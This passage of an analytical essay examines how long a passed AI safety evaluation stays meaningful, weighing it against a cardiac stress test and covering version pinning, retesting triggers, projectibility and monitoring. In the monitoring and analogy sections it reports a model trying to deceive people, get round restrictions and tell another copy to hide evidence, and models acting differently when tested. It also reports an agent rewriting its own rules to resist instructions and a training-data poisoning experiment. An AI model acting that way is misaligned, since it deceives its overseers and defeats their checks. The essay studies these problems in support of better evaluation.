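The ICML researchers also ran four small tests of deployed systems. They looked at replies that steer a user towards safety without refusing, which a count of refusals could miss. They also compared DeepSeek V3 across access points, compared languages within one system, and repeated tests over 30 days with settings meant to remove random variation. Behaviour could vary with each of these factors, but the researchers could not attribute the differences to a particular cause. An outsider who sees a different answer after 30 days may be seeing the effect of an update, a change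 in hosting or remaining randomness.

### Fixing the version

Customers can reduce this uncertainty with version pinning, which means requesting a fixed snapshot instead of a general name that may later refer to a newer model. They can then test that snapshot and decide when to switch.

Pinning mainly fixes the weights, and customers usually have to trust the provider even for that. The provider may still change the filters or the software around the model. Different hosts can also run the same model differently. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Some hosts store the weights with less numerical precision to save memory, but only one of the seven, Together AI, discloses the precision it uses. Replicate, another host, gives each version a content hash, a code calculated from its files, so a customer can check that the version in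 use is the one that was tested.

Providers also retire old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon kept it on its service until September. A customer who stays on a pinned model avoids the risk of switching, but the model may keep faults that newer versions have fixed.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for providers:

- **Capability:** A provider would carry out a full new evaluation if a model's abilities or refusals changed beyond a set limit, or if a new dangerous ability appeared.
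- **Behaviour:** It would update its public documentation if responses to a large, fixed set of prompts drifted beyond a set limit.
- **Components:** It would disclose changes to parts such as the system prompt, filters or tools within a fixed period.

The component trigger fills an important gap in EU guidance. Abraham and Bucknall report that the guidance sets a computing threshold for when someone has substantially modified a model, but that the threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the surrounding system. Disclosure alone may still be too weak, because adding one sentence to a system prompt can make a model fail a test it had passed. Under the proposal, a provider would catch such a failure only if it also reran its safety tests and those tests covered the affected behaviour.

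Outsiders could help check, but six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that may discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. They also acknowledge that providers could learn to do well on any fixed set of prompts while their models changed in other ways, so they suggest rotating the tests or keeping them private.

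### Rewriting "the model is safe"

Even with perfect records, a developer has to decide which changes matter to a particular pass. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats this as a question of projectibility, which is whether a result can justifiably be extended to specified new cases. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations can support incompatible predictions. Every emerald examined so far is green, but every one also fits the invented category "grue", which covers green things examined before a certain date and blue things first examined later. The observations alone can't show which category will fit the next emerald.

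A clean safety test raises the same problem. It fits the claim that a model refuses harmful requests, but it fits equally well the claim that the model refuses them in English, in short chats, without tools. Both claims imply that the model would pass the tests it was given, but only the first implies that it would refuse a harmful request in Yoruba. More English tests would not show which claim is true.

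Reynolds recommends describing both the tested case and the new case in five fields: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Where a field differs, someone needs further evidence that the difference doesn't matter. "The model is safe" fills in none of them properly. After 3,000 clean test conversations, a developer might replace it with this claim:

*With 95% confidence, snapshot A, used with system prompt 4 and filter 2, gives answers that our grader would label harmful in fewer than one in 1,000 English conversations of the kind users had in January, in new chats without tools or stored notes. We will rely on this result until 30 June unless a listed change occurs first.*

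| Field | Value in the claim | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Snapshot A, system prompt 4 and filter 2 | The developer fine-tunes the model or edits the prompt |
| Population | Conversations like those of English-speaking users in January | The product launches in Swahili or attracts many more teenagers |
| Conditions | New chats without tools or stored notes | The developer adds a web browser or memory |
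| Outcome | An answer that the grader labels harmful | People want to know about flattery or harmful actions |
| Period | January, extended to 30 June | July begins |

A change can invalidate several fields at once. If the developer turns the chatbot into an agent that sends email, the conditions change, and so does the outcome, because the main concern is now what the system does. Extending the claim from January to June also needs support. Rates of misbehaviour can vary from week to week, so a single week in January would be a weak basis for a claim about June. Reynolds suggests either checking the claim on later cases that the evaluator had set aside or declaring an event that triggers a retest.

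When a change breaks a field, the pass stops supporting the new claim, but that doesn't make the claim false. Reynolds illustrates this with an invented law firm that accepts errors in up to 3% of AI-assisted memos after review. One error in 200 memos on termination clauses gives an upper bound of 2.35% on the error rate, so the results support that use. With two errors in 200 under harder conditions, the bound is 3.11% and the question stays unresolved. For memos on notice periods, 18 errors in 200 defeat the claim. The firm has no results for a later version of the software, so that claim is also unresolved, and marking it as a failure would be as much a mistake as carrying over the pass.

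### Combining two passes

Developers often combine evidence about a model with evidence about its safeguards. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1% of conversations, and a filter blocked 90% of harmful answers in a separate test. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate that harmful answers will reach users in 0.1% of conversations, which is too low if the filter passed its test by catching obvious cases and this model's harmful answers are mostly subtle. If the filter catches only 30% of this model's harmful answers, the true rate is 0.7%.

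Reynolds gives the general form of the calculation. If B is the model's test result, D is what the model produces and Z is what finally happens, then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B),

with the sum taken over every possible D. The filter test supplies only P(Z | D), which doesn't depend on the model. Using it in place of P(Z | D, B) is generally justified only if the filter works equally well on the same type of output from any model. A test of the complete system would avoid this assumption.

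Legal research tools have failed in a related way. Some companies advertised theirs as free of invented information because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later study that found invented or misleading content in the answers to more than 17% of queries to tools from two major suppliers. The databases may well have been reliable, but nobody had shown that the answers were.

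### Retesting and monitoring

If every small change ended every pass, developers would have to test constantly. METR's time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. In theory the runs take a day, but METR says the evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because staff must prepare the model, repair faulty tasks and review possible cheating. METR also has too little capacity to test every important model. A company that changes its system prompt twice a week could not wait for an evaluation like this each time.

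Most changes need only a smaller test. *RADE* recommends running a fixed set of requests after every update, along with a fresh set that represents new uses. If an update changes the outcome for 1% of requests, 300 independent requests give about a 95% chance of finding at least one affected case. The developer can then reserve full evaluations for large differences, new dangerous capabilities or changes that invalidate a field of the original claim. A smaller test would still miss a rare but serious fault, so the amount of retesting should also depend on the stakes. A system that can move money should be retested more thoroughly than one that recommends films.

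How developers report results affects how much testing they have to repeat. An average can hide changes in opposite directions. In one public dataset that Reynolds describes, adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions typically changed a model's average score by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. If the developer keeps the individual results, a later evaluator can see which ones changed and may need to repeat only the relevant tests. An unchanged result isn't necessarily reassuring, because a serious fault may be present both before and after an update.

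Between tests, developers can monitor the system in use. Monitoring covers real requests and the complete system, including changes that nobody listed. It can reveal problems that release tests missed, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. But it often finds harm only after it has happened, which is too late if one failure could be catastrophic. It also misses anything the monitor can't recognise.

When monitoring finds little misbehaviour, the result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's internal monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol found incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get round restrictions, and in some it tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence. METR took some reassurance from this, because a company that catches such open misbehaviour would probably catch more serious misalignment too. It added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since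 they might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes that developers share evidence about internal incidents and about whether their agents could cause serious harm without being caught. Alongside its reports on individual models, METR carried out broader risk assessments in February and March 2026 and again from August to October. Repeated assessments of a company can cover models it never releases and changes it makes between releases, but their conclusions also go out of date as the company's systems change.

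## Where the cardiac comparison holds and where it fails

The man who passes a stress test and has a heart attack a week later makes a vivid warning about AI evaluation, but its force depends on how alike the two tests are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. One thing resembles another in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the other thing plausibly has that feature too. Applied to the man's story, the argument is:

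1. A cardiac stress test and an AI safety evaluation each take place at one time and measure a stand-in for the event people fear.
2. A patient with a normal stress test can have a heart attack soon afterwards.
3. Therefore, a model that passes a safety evaluation can cause serious harm soon afterwards.

This conclusion needs no analogy, because OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed its release tests and misbehaved within days. People usually have a stronger conclusion in mind, for example that a pass is about as reassuring as a normal stress test, or that it is worth almost nothing.

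An analogy needs a closer match to support a stronger conclusion. The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link between the features two things share and the feature being inferred from one to the other. She also ruled out analogies between things already known to differ in an essential property or cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why counting similarities is not enough. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect the same of congruent lines.

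### What the two tests share

Both tests measure a stand-in, which medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, so that nobody has to wait for the real event. Kaur applies to AI the medical rule that a surrogate supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard test set. The system will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. But real tasks do not come from that set, and the system may do much better at them, so its score is a lower limit on its ability.

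The two tests are also causally alike, because some faults leave the stand-in unchanged. A plaque that grows outwards barely narrows the artery. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The corrupted models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched uncorrupted models on standard benchmarks. Their scores may have been accurate, just as a man's normal scan can be accurate even though his plaque later ruptures. The analogy meets Hesse's causal condition for faults of this kind.

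In both fields, the risk that remains after a good result also depends on the base rate. Among the EVAREST patients with a normal test, 2.4% of men and 1.2% of women later had a heart attack or died of a cardiac cause. In the earlier AI example, 20% of models had a fault that appeared in one in 1,000 tests on average, and a model with 3,000 clean tests still had a 1.2% probability of having it. If only 2% of models had the fault, that probability would be about 0.1%.

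Cardiologists consider the base rate of heart disease before they order a test. Harvard Health reports that the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, advises doctors not to routinely offer exercise stress tests to people without symptoms or strong risk factors. A doctor can estimate a patient's risk from age, symptoms and medical history, but an AI evaluator usually has to guess whether the corresponding risk for a model is 20%, 2% or something else.

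### Reasons to trust a pass less than a normal stress test

Cardiologists know their base rates because they have followed thousands of similar patients for years, but OpenAI's study comparing forecasts with behaviour in use covered only four models.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why AI records are harder to combine than drug records. Regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug and are similar enough to compare. AI models differ more from one another, and both developers and customers modify them after release, so it is often unclear whether a finding about one model applies to the next.

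A large number of users does not solve this problem. When cases come in related groups, statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of cases, m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Kaur uses this formula for test prompts that resemble one another, but it also applies to copies of a model. If 1,000 companies run identical copies, they form one group of 1,000. On the question of whether the weights contain a hidden fault, the correlation is 1, because either every copy has the fault or none does. The effective sample size is therefore one.

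Copies of a model share its faults, so they can all fail together. Among 10,000 patients who each have a 1% risk of a heart attack, about 100 will have one, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. If a model has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, the expected number of faulty copies among 10,000 is also 100. But there is a 99% chance that no copy is faulty and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are. Reynolds warns that when developers build one tested component into many applications, a single mistaken assumption can cause the same failure repeatedly.

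Arteries also respond to exercise the same way whether or not a doctor is watching, whereas some models behave differently when they recognise a test. This makes it harder to check the test itself. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which evaluators run their test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and record how often they detect that ability. Developers routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. Even a high rate would be misleading if the reference model showed its ability openly and the model being evaluated concealed it.

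Another difference is that developers can keep training a model until it passes. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots and using the results to guide training. If developers stop training only when a model passes most of the tests, the released model will pass most of them whether or not it is safe. The report does not state this stopping rule, so it is an inference. Suppose that 20 successive snapshots all have a fault, and that each has an independent 5% chance of passing anyway. The chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

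The closest cardiac equivalent is a patient whose doctors open every severe narrowing and then repeat the stress test. The second result will probably be normal, but it is weak evidence about the milder plaques they left alone. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports a similar problem with a prompt for medical AI models. The prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge, but by 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. It also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. The article recommends that independent assessors compare the old and new versions on sealed cases not used in development.

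Finally, people search for inputs that make a model fail, whereas nobody searches for the exercise that would rupture a patient's plaque. If an attack works once in 100,000 attempts, a program that makes 100,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse or publish the successful input, so the original rate of one in 100,000 no longer describes the risk.

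### Advantages that cardiologists don't have

A developer can freeze a model's weights and test them a million times, whereas a heart changes between tests. An evaluator can also run the same checkpoint with and without a particular system prompt, and any difference beyond random variation must come from the prompt. Doctors cannot treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated at the same time, so they compare groups.

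Passing many tests can still give false reassurance if the tests differ from ordinary requests. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, most real users are not attackers, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks.

Developers can also undo a change to a model, as OpenAI did when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a doctor can't return an artery to its condition before a rupture. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends that developers of medical systems decide before release what level of clinical performance would make them reverse an update, even if automated scores had improved. Reversing an update doesn't repair harm already done or affect copies outside the developer's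 control. Someone who steals the weights of an unsafe model can run it, whereas Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will steal it to use.

Most changes to an AI system can be recorded, whereas disease progresses unseen. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent whose personality and rules were stored in a text file that changed 14 times in 30 days. The human operator made two of the edits. The agent made the other 12, deleting the phrase "eager to please" and giving itself the right to push back against instructions. Its weights never changed, so a test of the model alone would have missed all this. The agent itself ran an ordinary file comparison that revealed the edits. No scan can give a cardiologist such a complete history of a plaque. But the file comparison could not show whether the agent had improved or deteriorated,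 and Jeong argues that determining this requires monitoring over time.

Developers can also examine a model's internals. In one of Jeong's cases, the small model Gemma 2 2B correctly answered "Paris" after instruction training but failed eight of 24 perturbation tests, which interfere with a model's internal processing. An ordinary test would have shown only the correct answer. Still, Jeong compares current knowledge of models to the early study of anatomy, when doctors could describe an organ but not diagnose its diseases. Even in cardiology, doctors can now see many dangerous-looking plaques but cannot reliably predict which will cause a heart attack.

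### What "later" and "failure" mean

An artery can get worse even while the patient sleeps, but a frozen model has no equivalent of disease progression. If its software and hardware also stay the same, an input with a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer in January has the same chance in June.

The risk from a frozen model can still rise as attackers learn, users make new kinds of request and outside rules change. This is more like a patient taking up vigorous exercise than a plaque growing. For a frozen model, "later" mainly means after more inputs, some of them new, rather than after more time, as it does for a patient.

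A developer's warranty period would be more informative if it were limited by the number and kind of conversations instead of by months. A fault that appears in one of every 100,000 conversations would occur about once in 14 years at a clinic with 20 conversations a day, but ten times a day in a service with a million daily conversations. Calendar time is still a rough guide to how much people's requests may have changed.

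A heart attack is also much easier to define than an AI failure. Woodward and colleagues could identify heart attacks from standard diagnostic codes in hospital records. Even in their study, the test's predictive value depended on which outcome was measured. A positive test predicted heart attacks but not death from any cause, for which the hazard ratio after adjustment for other risks was 0.96.

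AI evaluators have to consider outcomes as different as flattery, deception and help with weapons. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that developers deliberately make these systems open-ended, so it is hard to specify what to measure. Even to assess misinformation alone, evaluators need to check a model's answers for accuracy, study whether people believe the errors, and study how the errors spread through society.

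Some harms may also be new. According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug regulators usually look for a manageable list of dangers, such as liver damage, which researchers have studied for decades. AI evaluators, however, may not have thought of the most important danger. The same article gives the example of financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

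The cardiac comparison therefore works best when it is limited to one specific failure. "The model gave no useful help with chemical weapons in the evaluation" is comparable to "the stress test found no sign of a severe narrowing". "The model is safe" is closer to "the patient is healthy", which no stress test can establish.

### One model in two systems

Suppose an insurer uses the same checkpoint for two jobs. In the first, the model sorts incoming letters into claims, complaints and other post. The insurer runs a frozen copy on its own computers, without memory or tools. In the second, the model settles small claims as an agent. It keeps notes, can send payments and receives an update every month. In January, the insurer tests each system on 3,000 cases picked at random from that system's real work and finds no serious errors. The upper bound on each system's rate of serious errors is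 0.1%.

Unlike a heart patient, who may deteriorate unnoticed, the letter sorter cannot have become worse at January's letters, so the insurer would gain little by repeating January's tests every few months. It should instead watch for changes in the letters it receives. A redesigned claim form would be a good reason to test a fresh sample, whether the form arrived in February or three years later. The pass also never ruled out errors. If the insurer receives 10,000 letters a month, the bound allows about ten serious mistakes a month from the start.

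The cardiac comparison overstates how long the agent's passed evaluation can be relied on. American guidance allows doctors to rely on a normal stress test with imaging for a year, but the agent would receive 12 updates in that time. If each had an independent 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that none did would be only about 54%. The agent's notes would also change, which makes it more like a patient than the letter sorter is. Copies in different branches would collect different notes, so a good record in one branch would gradually become weaker evidence about the others.

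But the insurer can do things for the agent that a cardiologist can't do for a patient. Before each update, it can test a copy with the current notes and simulated payments, and keep the old version if the new one fails. It can also compare the notes with those from the previous month. By June, the January result is weak evidence about the agent in use, but it is still a useful baseline for these comparisons.

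### The wider comparison with medicine

Several authors compare AI evaluation with medicine more generally. Jeong argues that doctors and AI engineers have the same basic problem, since both must look after a complex system whose internal state they cannot directly perceive. On this view, benchmarks are diagnostic tests. Jeong answers the objection that this treats AI models as living things by saying that the similarity lies in the problem, so models need not be alive or conscious. This is a fair reply, but it supports only borrowing methods, such as repeated examinations and standard case reports. It gives no reason to expect a number from cardiology, such as the length of a warranty period, to apply to AI.

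Other authors draw lessons from drugs and vaccines. Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers need to monitor AI systems after release as well as test them beforehand. They cite a US reporting system that helped doctors discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The discovery led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Kaur recalls that after disasters such as thalidomide, medicine began to require trials large enough to support the claims people made from them, rather than concluding that drug trials were uninformative.

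In one way, a drug trial is a better comparison than a stress test, which concerns only one patient. A trial supports claims about millions of later doses of the same drug, and the copies of a frozen checkpoint are also identical, though the people who use them vary. The comparison fails when developers update the model, since a company that altered its drug every month could not keep relying on the original trial.

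Critics of the drug comparison mostly object to using it as a plan for regulation. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on conditions that AI mostly lacks, including a clearly defined product and well-understood harms, though new policies or changes in the industry could create them. They also acknowledge flaws in drug regulation, citing a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research by 2013. The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research organisation, draws lessons from the FDA but calls the idea of an "FDA for AI" a "crude formulation".

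The narrowest version of the cardiac analogy avoids most of these objections because it does not depend on hearts and models changing in the same way:

*A test can correctly find nothing wrong with a stand-in while a cause of harm that it does not measure is already present. This is true of stress tests and of some AI safety evaluations. A correct pass on such an evaluation can therefore leave a risk of serious harm soon afterwards.*

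Estimating that risk for an AI model requires evidence about the model, its updates and how people use it, which cardiac records can't provide.
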